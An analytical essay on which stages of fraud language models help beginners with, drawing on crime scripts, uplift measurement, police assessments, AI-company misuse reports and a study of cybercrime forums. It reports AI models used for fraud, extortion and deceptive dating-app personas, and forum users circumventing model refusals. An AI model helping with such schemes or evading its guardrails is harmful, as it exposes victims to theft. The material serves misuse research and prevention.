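# Which stages of a fraud language models make easier for beginners

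## How a fraud divides into stages, and what "easier for a beginner" means

Fraud is the crime of deceiving someone for gain. In English law, a person commits one form of it, fraud by false representation, if they dishonestly make a representation that they know is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend to gain by it or to cause somebody else a loss. Familiar examples are the romance scam, in which the offender courts a victim online and then asks for money, and phishing, in which the offender uses a message that seems to come from a bank to trick the reader into giving up a password.

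A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes fluent replies to whatever a user types. Much of fraud is writing and talking, but whether such a model could turn a person with no skill into a working fraudster depends on the rest of the job. A persuasive message earns nothing unless there is an account or a website behind it, somebody to reply when the victim writes back, and a way to collect the money without being caught.

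### Crime scripts

Criminologists use crime scripts, which are step-by-step descriptions of how a type of crime is carried out, from preparation to getting away with the proceeds. Derek Cornish introduced the idea in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He borrowed it from cognitive science, where Schank and Abelson had used the word "script" for the knowledge people use to get through routine situations. Their favourite example was a restaurant visit, in which the early steps make the later ones possible: enter, wait for a seat, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave.

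Cornish meant scripts to be used in situational crime prevention, which tries to make crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than change the offender's character. People who designed such measures knew a lot about a few stages of a crime, such as the choice of target, but little about the others. With a full script, they could see every stage at which they could interfere, including the routine ones before and after the crime itself.

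Cornish's most developed example is "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which he divided into five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. With only two ways of carrying out each scene, there are 2⁵, or 32, routes through the crime. He also noted that different people often perform the different scenes of a complex crime. Some of them can therefore need very little skill even when the crime as a whole requires a great deal.

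He also expected the scripts of beginning or occasional offenders to be "relatively poorly articulated", while experienced offenders would have alternatives ready for the things that commonly go wrong. This draws on a distinction from psychology between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it, with practice turning the first into the second. A language model can supply facts on demand, but it is much less obvious whether it can also replace practice by advising a novice each time something goes wrong.

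Later writers have found the method useful but imprecise. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, describe "pinch points" for prevention before the crime (getting false identity papers, for example), during it, and after it, when the offender has to sell the loot. They also note that a script with ten decision points and three options at each has nearly 60,000 variants, too many to be useful, while a script with only a few general stages hides places where somebody could intervene. Borrion, a researcher at University College London, observed that most authors draw up their scripts by intuition rather than a structured method, so two scripts of the same fraud can differ without either being wrong. Crime scripts are still used, for example in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a project on automatic scam detection that places each thing a scammer says within a crime script and uses the result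 to label training data for language models.

### What scripts of internet fraud have in common

Leclerc and Morgenthaler reviewed crime scripts for internet fraud in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology in 2023. They screened almost 2,000 records and kept 19 studies of crimes such as phishing, romance scams and investment fraud, as well as ransomware, a related crime. Three elements recurred in these studies. Offenders communicate with the victim. They recruit "enablers", people outside the core group who do a necessary part of the work, such as programmers, callers or a bank employee who passes on customer details. They also use money mules, people whose bank or payment accounts receive stolen money and pass it on.

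The fullest phishing script in the review comes from 45 Dutch court cases. In it, the group forms, gets its websites, messages and other resources, recruits its mules, and only then contacts victims. Cash-out, which means receiving the money, moving it out of reach and disguising its origin, comes near the end of a fraud but needs preparation near the beginning. The mules often hand over their bank cards for a commission, and other recruits work for a small fee. Leclerc and Morgenthaler explain that without mules, the money would go straight to the offenders' own accounts, where a bank or the police could easily identify them.

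They think it unlikely that these crimes could happen without at least some of the enablers. There are reasons to soften that claim for a person working alone. Many of the 19 studies covered only a few stages, and several relied on police files or court records, which probably over-represent groups large enough to attract an investigation. The review's appendix also includes a Dutch script for sending companies false invoices in which no step involves recruiting anybody. Some frauds seem to be within reach of one person, though they may be smaller or end sooner.

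### Five stages

For the purpose of asking where a language model helps, five stages are enough.

- Planning: choosing the kind of fraud and the kind of victim, and learning how it works.
- Content and false identities: writing the messages and inventing the person or company that sends them, with pictures and documents to match.
- Technical setup: websites, accounts and any software.
- Victim handling: first contact, the conversation, and persuading the victim to pay.
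- Cash-out: everything that happens to the money from then on.

This division has no separate stage for recruiting. Hiring a programmer counts as technical setup and recruiting a money mule counts as cash-out, no matter when the offender does it.

Two other divisions recur in research on language models and fraud. The first is from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) splits fraud into six stages, with test questions for each. The second is based on interviews about romance-baiting, a scam in which the offender builds an emotional bond over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) calls the scam's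 three phases Hook (mass first contact and screening), Line (building trust) and Sinker (taking the money).

| Five stages | Six stages of Mai and colleagues | Three phases of Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning and preparation; intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Mostly before Hook, though Hook includes screening victims |
| Content and false identities | Falsification | No separate phase; the false persona runs through Hook and Line |
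| Technical setup | The websites in falsification; the tools in planning and preparation | No separate phase; Sinker depends on a fake investment platform |
| Victim handling | Engagement and execution; much of scaling | Hook, Line and most of Sinker |
| Cash-out | None | The end of Sinker, where the group launders the proceeds |

The match is inexact in places. "Evasion", the Institute's name for adapting tactics to avoid detection, has no row because an offender may need it at any point. "Scaling", which means reaching more potential targets through more channels, is more a way of repeating a fraud than a step in one.

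The gap in the bottom row matters more. The Institute's fourth stage ends when the victim hands over information or assets, and neither of the two later stages covers moving the money. This is probably because Mai and colleagues based their framework on the law of fraud by false representation, which defines the offence by what the offender says and intends, regardless of what happens to the proceeds. That is sensible for a test of models that produce text, but the scores cannot show whether a model makes laundering easier. Other tests stop at a similar point. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had models play a dishonest seller in an online marketplace and followed each conversation as far as the payment, but did not test setting up marketplace and payment accounts.

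### Three people who get called beginners

A beginner here is a person acting alone or nearly alone, without technical training, fraud experience or criminal contacts. That person is responsible for every stage of the fraud. Writers on AI and crime often use "beginner", "novice" or "low-skilled" for two kinds of people in quite different positions.

One kind of beginner is the untrained worker inside an organised group. Many romance-baiting operations run from scam compounds. These are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where large numbers of workers, often trafficked, carry out online frauds for a criminal group. Gressel and colleagues found that new workers there need no experience, because the group gives them training, a playbook and prepared dialogue. When a victim is ready to invest, the worker has to pass the conversation to senior staff. The worker may know very little about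 fraud, but doesn't have to build websites or launder money.

The other kind of beginner is a skilled programmer who is new to fraud. This person may need only an afternoon for the technical setup, but lacks a sense of how victims think and somebody to receive the money.

Mai and colleagues distinguished some of these people by writing each of their scenarios for a non-technical individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group. The non-technical individual is close to the beginner defined above. The compound worker has no exact counterpart, because the third profile describes the group and not its least skilled member. Being "without criminal contacts" is also a matter of degree, since a newcomer to a criminal forum may work alone and still get advice from other members every day.

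### More than the same person could do anyway

Showing that a beginner used a model successfully is not enough to show that the model made the difference. The usual term for the difference is uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as the advantage a determined user gains from a model relative to search engines, open documents and ordinary software. They express it as a ratio,

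U = (performance of the person with the model) / (performance of the person without it),

so that U = 1 means no help and U = 5 means five times the performance. To measure it properly they want three groups in an experiment: people without AI but with the usual tools, the model on its own, and people with the model. The middle group is there to reveal cases in which the person merely passes on what the model produced.

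If the person could do nothing unaided, the bottom of the fraction is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that somebody harmless has become a threat. In fraud it is easy to trigger that warning by mistake. If a beginner cannot write a web page, a model that writes one gives infinite uplift compared with working unaided. But offenders can copy or buy ready-made kits (scripts, templates, websites or services), and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, report that most cybercrime relies on such pre-made material. Compared with using a kit, the same model may save the beginner an evening's work, or no work at all.

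Uplift in fraud is best defined as what a person can achieve with a model beyond what they could achieve with web search, ready-made kits and other people's help. This is a stricter comparison than most studies use. The biology experiment *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had a model with novices who had only the internet. The UK tests used basic web search as the comparison, as the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains, and relied on experts to judge what a search would have found. A model could show uplift in either comparison and still give beginners nothing they couldn't already buy.

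Labour substitution is a different effect, in which a model does work that a group already knew how to do and paid or forced people to do. A scam compound that replaces fifty typists with software has learned nothing new, though it may steal more, or steal the same amount at lower cost. The same software can count as uplift for a lone beginner, who never had fifty typists, because it can hold fifty conversations at once and a web search can't. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for hacking, between "capability uplift", which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

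### One narrow stage

Making one stage of a fraud easier does not necessarily lead to more fraud. The effect depends on whether that stage is the bottleneck, the one that limits how much the whole operation can achieve. Easing any other stage changes little. Rodriguez and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any stage that presents the attacker with significant hurdles. Hughes and colleagues distinguish barriers to entry, such as a skill that a newcomer must have before starting, from bottlenecks that stop an established operation from growing. For example, a website may be hard to build, but one site can serve many victims until somebody takes it down, while the fraudster has to repeat the conversations and cash-out for every theft.

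Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner can make enough first contacts each week to support 40 completed thefts, manage enough conversations for 4, and cash out 2. She completes 2 thefts a week, because her output equals the smallest of the three numbers. If a language model multiplies her capacity for contact and conversation by ten, the numbers become 400, 40 and 2, and she still completes 2 thefts a week.

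Beginner B starts from 40, 1 and 2. He completes only 1 theft a week because he is poor at talking to victims. With the same model, his numbers become 400, 10 and 2. His output doubles to 2 thefts a week but goes no higher, because he can still cash out only 2.

| Invented case | Contact | Conversation | Cash-out | Thefts completed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A with a model | 400 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
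| B alone | 40 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B with a model | 400 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| A buying cash-out, no model | 40 | 4 | 50 | 4 |
| A buying cash-out, with a model | 400 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

An experiment on conversation alone would measure an uplift of 10 for both A and B, but over the whole fraud the uplift is 1 for A and 2 for B. A barrier to entry is the extreme case, because a capacity of zero at any stage makes the output zero.

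The arithmetic treats the stages as independent, but they aren't quite independent for someone working alone, because they all take up the same person's time. If A can cash out only 2 thefts because she has only five hours left for it, a model that takes over her conversations and frees another fifteen hours could raise the figure to 8. If she is held back because she has no account she dares to use, the extra hours won't help. So it matters why a stage limits the number of thefts, as well as by how much.

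The last two rows of the table show what happens if A can pay someone else to do the stage she is worst at. Suppose a service will cash out up to 50 thefts a week for 30 per cent of the proceeds, and each theft brings in £100. Without a model, using the service takes A from 2 thefts to 4 and from £200 to £280 after the fee, which is hardly worth the risk of trusting a stranger. With the model, she completes 40 thefts and keeps £2,800. The model added nothing to her output when she did the cash-out herself, but now multiplies it by ten. It also raises the fee below which using the service leaves her better off, from 50 per cent of the proceeds to 95 per cent.

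So the claim that cash-out protects the public from beginners with models holds only if beginners cannot buy cash-out as a service. The commissions in the Australian review show that some offenders can buy it, but most of those offenders worked with a group. A beginner by definition has no criminal contacts, no reputation to offer and no court to turn to if the service keeps all the money. If models bring in many newcomers and the number of usable mule accounts does not grow, the newcomers will bid against one another for the same accounts. The fee will then rise towards that 95 per cent, and most of the gain will go to whoever controls the mules.

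## The view that models lower the bar across the whole operation

Police agencies often say that AI makes fraud easier but don't specify which stages. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly assessment of internet crime by Europol, the European Union's police agency, is typical. Europol writes that as AI tools become more accessible, "cybercriminals are able to lower the barrier to ...", run larger operations and be less directly involved in them.

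INTERPOL, which links national police forces around the world, makes the same claim about fraud in particular, writing in its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) that generative AI has "lowered the barriers for entry into fraud". It expects the scale of fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is more widely available and barriers to entry are low. It also writes that AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own, "can autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes".

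The most concrete version of the claim comes from Fiji. *AI fuels new wave of online scams, Police warn* (Nagatalevu, 2026) reports a talk that Avinesh Dutt, an inspector in the Fiji police's cybercrime unit, gave at a conference of the public prosecutor's office. Dutt said that scam centres used to need buildings, staff and equipment, but that criminals can now set up with AI and start targeting victims almost at once. The article puts the time needed at under 48 hours, but quotes Dutt as saying "less than 24 hours".

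Dutt gave no case or data for either number. He also counted only the time until the offender starts contacting victims, before anyone has paid. He compared AI with a building full of staff, which a person working alone with a copied website never needed. Still, if setting up a fraud takes a weekend, a beginner can fail several times and try again.

### How a little help at every stage could add up

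The agencies could make a stronger argument for this view than they do. Fairly modest help at every stage can greatly increase the share of beginners who complete a fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of the five stages and gives up at the first failure. About 3 beginners in 100 then complete a fraud (0.5⁵). If a model raises the chance at every stage to 80 per cent, about 33 in 100 complete one, roughly ten times as many.

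More beginners succeed even if the model doesn't help with cash-out. If the chance of getting through that stage stays at 50 per cent and the chance for each of the other four rises to 80 per cent, about 20 beginners in 100 succeed, more than six times as many as before.

Help with the early stages can increase the number of people who ever complete a first fraud, even if each of them soon runs into the same limit on how much they can steal. This doesn't contradict the earlier arithmetic on bottlenecks, which concerned that limit for a single offender.

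The argument's weakest assumption is that everyone has a reasonable chance at every stage. If only 1 beginner in 100 can get stolen money out safely, the same help raises successes from about 6 in 10,000 to about 41. The ratio is unchanged, but this still adds very few new offenders. The broad view therefore needs evidence that beginners get real help at several stages and have a way to complete the rest.

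### What the police agencies base it on

Europol and INTERPOL treat AI as one of several things that make entry easier for beginners. Europol calls criminal forums "key entry points for aspiring cybercriminals", where newcomers find tutorials, recruiters and people to vouch for them. It also says entry is getting easier partly because of crime-as-a-service, the buying of criminal work from specialists. In one such service, seven Latvians supplied phone numbers from 40,000 SIM cards, which customers used to open more than 49 million online accounts before police arrested the group in October 2025. INTERPOL writes that AI, cryptocurrencies and rented fraud platforms have "collectively lowered barriers to entry".

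A beginner could use the forums and the rented services without any model, and neither agency tries to separate the effect of these resources from that of AI.

Europol mostly describes established groups using AI. Criminal networks use models to help with coding and to write conversation scripts for call-centre staff. They also use voice bots to screen potential victims before a human takes over. INTERPOL's profile of fraud offenders, which draws on data from its member countries, describes them as "highly-organized, skilled and adaptable". Police probably send INTERPOL their larger cross-border cases, so the profile may miss people working alone. But INTERPOL also says that fraudsters have only moderate resources, which it attributes to low start-up costs.

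INTERPOL's footnote for its claim about autonomous agents leads to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), in which the company that makes Claude describes criminals it caught using the model. INTERPOL lists steps such as stealing passwords, entering computer systems, selecting valuable data and calculating a ransom. These match a case in which an offender had Claude's coding agent break into networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations, and then demanded money, sometimes more than $500,000, to keep their data private. The case is poor evidence that an agent can run a fraud from start to finish, because it involved hacking and extortion and nobody had to believe in a false lover or a false investment.

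Europol was more cautious and called agents "a developing driver for crime". That judgement rests largely on what police saw in 2025 and may already be out of date. In most of the hacking operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), models carried out or coordinated the work. People chose the targets and reviewed what the models had stolen.

INTERPOL also estimates that AI-enabled frauds are "4.5 times more profitable" than others, citing a January 2026 article on cryptocurrency scams by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. INTERPOL applies the figure to financial fraud in general and doesn't explain which schemes are in each group or whether they are otherwise alike. If the comparison is between scams that use AI and scams that don't, part of the difference may come from who uses it. Larger and richer groups are probably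 more likely to pay for AI tools, and they would earn more anyway, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate of what a beginner gains.

### Anthropic's fraud cases

Better evidence comes from companies that can see what offenders ask their models to do. In a 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that criminals use AI "for all stages of fraud operations" and reported that people with few technical skills had done work that once took years of training. The table sorts its fraud cases from that report, and one from 2026, by the five stages.

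| Case | Stages where the model did work | What people did | Was the offender a beginner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim profiles from stolen data (2025) | Planning | Obtained the data; carried out any fraud that followed | No, skilled in data processing |
| Stolen-card shop (2025) | Technical setup | Ran the shop and its invitation-only membership | No, technically sophisticated |
| Romance-scam bot (2025) | Content; wording of replies to victims | Built the bot; its users dealt with the victims and the money | Not known for the users |
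| Synthetic-identity service (2025) | Parts of the technical setup | Not described | Not known |
| North Korean job fraud (2025) | False identities; handling of employers, including the work itself | Took part in interviews; passed on the wages | Low in skill, but part of a state programme |
| Fake dating apps (2026) | Technical setup; content; most of the conversation | Ran the business; made video calls | No, an app studio with staff |

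The North Korean case comes closest to supporting the broad view. The workers used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for the North Korean state. Claude helped them invent work histories, write applications, prepare for interviews and, once they were hired, do the work. Programming the visible part of websites and apps made up 61 per cent of their use, and interview preparation made up 10 per cent. About 80 per cent of their use was consistent with already having a job.

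Anthropic found that these workers appeared unable to write code, or even to communicate professionally, without the model. Earlier North Korean workers had trained for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many the regime could send out. Anthropic believes that AI has removed this limit. If that is right, the model saved labour and also let the regime use people it could not have placed in such jobs before.

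This case calls for some caution because Anthropic inferred the workers' lack of skill from what they asked. Its simulated examples include a question about how to use an email program, which is decent evidence, although competent programmers also give models simple work. More importantly, the workers had a state's support, and their victims were employers who received work in return for a regular salary. That is quite different from persuading a stranger to hand over her savings.

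The romance-scam bot is more likely to have reached real beginners. It ran on a messaging app, had more than 10,000 users a month and offered models from several companies, advertising Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Users could have it write replies to a victim or improve the pictures on a false profile. Anthropic argues that this lets people write persuasive messages in a language they don't speak well. But it describes the service rather than the customers, who may have included both first-time and experienced offenders, and there is no count of how many received any money. The users also relied on a tool that somebody else had designed for romance scams, so the model was responsible for only part of whatever they achieved.

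The offenders in two of the other cases were clearly skilled. One, active on a Russian-speaking forum, had Claude sort data that malware had copied from victims' computers and build profiles of the victims' habits. The other used Claude's coding agent to improve a shop that checked and resold stolen card details. Anthropic says such a system would normally take a team of developers, which suggests that Claude saved a lot of labour for someone who already knew the trade. Very little is known about the synthetic-identity service, because the details under that heading repeat those of the card shop.

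The report's clearest example of an unskilled person building something complicated is a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller, based in the UK, apparently could not have written the encryption without Claude, yet offered packages for $400 to $1,200. However, the software was for other criminals, and the seller already knew where to find them.

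Anthropic's conclusion about low-skilled offenders and its claim about "all stages" are based on different people. The low-skilled offenders were a ransomware seller and employees of a state. The claim about "all stages" combines several offenders, each of whom used the model for part of a criminal supply chain. Anthropic did not identify anyone in 2025 who lacked skill and ran a complete fraud alone.

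### The dating apps

By 2026 one operation was using models for several stages at once. Anthropic found that a China-based app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and paid for more with credit bought in the app, so the studio could earn money from the conversations without asking victims for a bank transfer.

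Roughly one profile in four belonged to a real person. The studio hired these people to do what Claude could not, mainly making live video calls and following users back on social media, which helped convince doubtful users that the app was real. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to tap, and a third model made the profile pictures.

This case is good evidence that models can do the technical work and most of the talking in the same deception, with real victims who keep paying. Anthropic describes it as showing both "the reach and the limitations" of current models. The case is much weaker evidence about beginners, because the studio had employees, could recruit and pay casual workers, and had a way to take payments. A person with none of these could copy the personas fairly easily, but would still need an app that people use and a way to collect their money.

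In the same report's part on hacking, Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and judges it by speed, scale and depth. The dating apps would score highly on scale. But the definition is looser than is useful here, because it counts an expert's gains as much as a novice's and leaves out kits and hired help. A case can therefore show great uplift in Anthropic's sense and none for beginners.

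### What the FBI's figures count

If models were bringing many newcomers into fraud, crime statistics might show some sign of it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893,346,472. That is 2.2 per cent of the roughly one million complaints in 2025 and 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses.

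A complaint gets the label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label could therefore cover a victim who suspects a cloned voice, or one who invested in a fake scheme that promised profits from AI trading software. It leaves out victims who chatted with a model for weeks without ever suspecting it. The FBI's comparison tables show no figures for the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to look at yet.

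Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses and $8.6 billion of losses overall. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraud didn't depend on AI.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint is about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses, makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. The gap narrows or reverses within the same type of crime, so the overall averages are not good evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative.

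| Type of complaint | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints of the type |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | about $145,000 | about $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | about $224,000 | about $123,000 |
| Tech or customer support | about $33,900 | about $44,700 |
| Confidence or romance | about $30,400 | about $40,100 |

These averages are the losses reported to the FBI divided by the number of complaints. Some of the groups are small. Only 135 AI-related complaints concern business email compromise, in which the offender poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The breakdown by type also covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. The averages are too rough to put a value on AI, let alone support a general multiplier.

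None of this shows who the offenders were, because complaints record what happened to victims, who usually don't know whether they were dealing with a novice. Where the FBI does comment on offenders, it points to organised groups. It attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use forced labour.

### From a case to uplift

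Case reports are the main support for the broad view, but they suffer from selection bias. Anthropic writes that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That selection would leave out a beginner who had a chatbot write a clumsy message and earned nothing.

This selection makes it hard to draw conclusions either way. An offender with 20 apps is more newsworthy than a student with one false profile, so the shortage of beginners in published cases is weak evidence that there are few of them. Detection may have the opposite effect and make beginners overrepresented. Anthropic observes in its discussion of biology that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, and such users are presumably easier to catch. A larger collection, such as Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, depends less on a few remarkable cases, but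 it too includes only people the company caught.

A more basic problem is that no case shows what the offender would have managed without the model. The card seller might have hired a programmer, and users of the romance bot could have used translation software and copied scripts. The North Korean case comes closest to a comparison, because earlier workers did the same jobs without AI after long training. But the two groups were different people working at different times, and other things may also have changed.

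Defenders of case evidence have a good reply to some of these criticisms, which is that investigators see real operations and laboratory researchers don't. Anthropic argues, in the case of biological weapons, that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that anyone would use it to do harm. It adds that AI companies see real-world use that even governments cannot. The same holds for fraud, since no experiment with volunteers would have run 4,700 false personas on 25,000 people who had not agreed to take part.

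Real operations can also show where models fall short. The dating-app studio had software that could talk to thousands of people, but it still paid humans to make video calls. Because the studio had good reason to avoid that expense, its hiring is probably more reliable evidence of a limit than a low test score. The limit may not last as live imitation of faces and voices improves.

Company records could also help measure uplift. In one of its biology cases, Anthropic reviewed a researcher's exchanges with two of its weaker models and judged that the help was mainly clerical. Investigators could do the same for a fraud, listing each thing the offender asked for and checking whether a web search or a ready-made kit would have supplied it. Anthropic published no such estimate for the dating apps. The method would miss whatever the offender did elsewhere, including with other companies' models.

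Criminal investigations could fill more of the gaps in the evidence, because police can seize a suspect's phone, trace payments and look up previous convictions. The most useful case would involve a first-time offender without accomplices, whose chat history covered several stages of the fraud and whose bank records showed how the offender moved the money out. Europol and INTERPOL cite no such case when they write about barriers to entry. Even a conviction would leave some doubt about what the defendant could have done without a chatbot, unless the phone also held a record of earlier failed attempts.

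## The view that beginners gain little because skill was not the obstacle

In a March 2026 paper, Hughes and colleagues from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde argue that language models have brought few newcomers into crime because a lack of technical skill was not what kept newcomers out. They searched for accounts of novices becoming working criminals with the help of models and found hardly any. If there were many such novices, some would probably have said so on the underground forums where newcomers look for help.

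Their subject is cybercrime in general, including hacking and attacks that knock websites offline, so only part of their evidence concerns fraud.

### Nearly 100,000 forum threads

The posts come from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts held at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and kept the whole of any thread that contained one. They then dropped threads started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That left 97,895 threads, running up to 10 December 2025.

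Not all of these threads were about AI, because words like "model" and "prompt" have other uses. The researchers ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, which produced 122 topics and a remainder that fitted none of them. The 11 topics they identified as AI-related never drew more than 100 new threads in a month. That figure probably understates interest in AI, since the program put 44 per cent of the threads on six boards devoted to AI in the remainder.

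Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. The other 2,603 came from a language model's search for talk of "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The language model labelled 106 of its picks as cases of someone overcoming a barrier, but the researchers found that the labels were almost always wrong and didn't use them. Their conclusion about beginners is therefore a judgement based on wide reading rather than a count.

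Threads picked by the model make up four-fifths of those read closely, and they lean heavily towards coding. If novices were succeeding with generated code, it should have appeared in this sample. The evidence on the writing and talking parts of fraud is thinner, because it comes mainly from the other 600 threads and the extra reading.

### Kits came first

The argument starts with the history of hacking tools. In the 1980s, a small number of skilled people built their own. Later offenders sold such tools, then sold help with using them, and eventually found that renting out the finished service paid better. Each change reduced what the buyer needed to know, so most offenders came to rely on ready-made kits. Hughes and colleagues think that organisation, administration and business sense matter more to success than programming.

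If lack of skill was not what held beginners back, a model that writes code mostly replaces code they could already copy. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled forum members gained little from vibe coding compared with ready-made scripts.

Chatbots sold for crime did no better. Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised models without guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Forum members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and complained that the code didn't work without an expert's help. The researchers saw no significant evidence that novices used these products successfully to learn or to build working tools. People who said they had developed one of the products wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

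The premise that skill was not the obstacle is convincing for technical setup but less so for dealing with victims. A kit can include opening messages and prepared replies, but these don't help when a victim asks something unexpected. Writing well and speaking the victim's language are also skills, but Hughes and colleagues mean technical skill when they say that skill matters little.

### Learning from other people

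Hughes and colleagues also argue that newcomers learn crime from other people and value the company as much as the knowledge. Forum members complained about chatbot-written posts, and one objected that human contact was the whole reason for visiting. Some forum owners added their own chatbots to revive interest, but many members were unimpressed. The researchers conclude that other writers have overstated how much unrestricted models help people learn to hack.

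Asking forum members about this leaves out people who never joined a forum, and someone content to put questions to a chatbot in private has less reason to join. Members also described falling traffic and an ageing, less active user base. That could mean that fewer people are taking up cybercrime, but it could also mean that newcomers are asking chatbots instead. Hughes and colleagues mention another possibility, that these communities have moved to messaging and video platforms.

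A model can't introduce a beginner to a money mule or vouch for either one to the other. This is a better reason to think that forums still matter than the sense of belonging they offer, because even a beginner who doesn't care about belonging would need this help.

### Spotting the model's mistakes

The third premise is that models mainly help people who can tell when the output is wrong. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT supplied one that worked the first time. That member already knew what the script had to do and how to test it. Others warned that a user who doesn't understand programming won't know which part of the code has broken, or even how to ask the model to fix it. When one member posted a method for disguising malicious software with a model's help, a more experienced one joked that security analysts would have little trouble with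 such opponents.

Hughes and colleagues also cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19 per cent longer with them. It supports the premise poorly, because the developers were experienced and, on this theory, should have gained the most. The tools they used are also long out of date.

The premise fits fraud less well than programming. Checking code takes training, but almost anyone can judge whether a message in their own language sounds friendly. Beginners can't check a message in a language they don't know, though a victim may forgive small errors in it. The most damaging mistakes in fraud are more likely to be errors of judgement, such as asking for money too soon, which a beginner may well miss.

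### Guardrails and crowded schemes

Guardrails are the fourth part of the argument. Forum members had some early success getting mainstream models to drop their refusals, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. Some turned to models they could run on their own computers, but these models were slower and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails, even when people can get round them, add enough trouble and cost to hold back novices who want to work on a large scale.

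The premise that refusals hold beginners back is in some tension with the one about kits. If kits already do the job, a refusal makes little difference to a beginner. But if refusals are the obstacle, models would help beginners without them, and the protection may weaken as open models improve. Both premises can be true of different tasks. A beginner can copy a website whatever a model refuses to do. Hughes and colleagues also found people selling fake nude images, which suggests that customers couldn't easily get a mainstream model to make them, though in that case skill was an obstacle. Many of the smaller jobs in a fraud, such as designing a logo, also look innocent, so models may never refuse them.

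The last premise is saturation, meaning that a scheme stops making money as more people automate it. Hughes and colleagues take the idea from a model of criminal start-ups by the computer scientist Ross Anderson and others, in which competition for resources eventually stops growth. The clearest example on the forums is search-ranking spam, which involves mass-producing web pages designed to rank high on Google and earn advertising money. From 2024, members complained of falling income, partly because Google's AI summaries answer questions before anyone clicks on a page. Many responded by having models write even more pages, which adds to the glut.

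Romance scammers had similar complaints. They thought potential victims had become warier of automated chat, and that some were now turning directly to chatbots for romance. Some members thought they could make more money by offering a real person at a higher price. In a discussion of AI-generated influencers, one member guessed that if 5,000 people on the forum copied the scheme, 4,995 would fail.

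However, fraud can do more harm in total even if each offender earns little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 offenders running one kind of scam take £100,000 a week between them, or £1,000 each. Models then make it possible for another 900 people to join, and the total rises to £150,000. The average offender now makes only £150, so a typical beginner gains little, as Hughes and colleagues would predict. But ten times as many people are committing the fraud, and victims are losing 50% more.

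Saturation can explain why newcomers make little money, but not why there would be few of them. If the crowding comes from new entrants, it suggests that the barrier has fallen. It could also come from existing offenders who each send out more messages. The forum posts don't show which is the case.

### Where forum members do use models

Hughes and colleagues found that most real adoption was in schemes that already depended on high volume and tiny returns. One common method, which need not be fraudulent, is selling e-books written by a chatbot. Such schemes often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week and still involve a lot of copying, pasting and editing by hand. The table shows the main findings alongside the five stages.

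| Activity | What forum members described | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Search-ranking spam | Models write articles for ready-made web templates; people still edit heavily | Content |
| Social media bots | Generated material makes automated accounts look more human | Content; technical setup |
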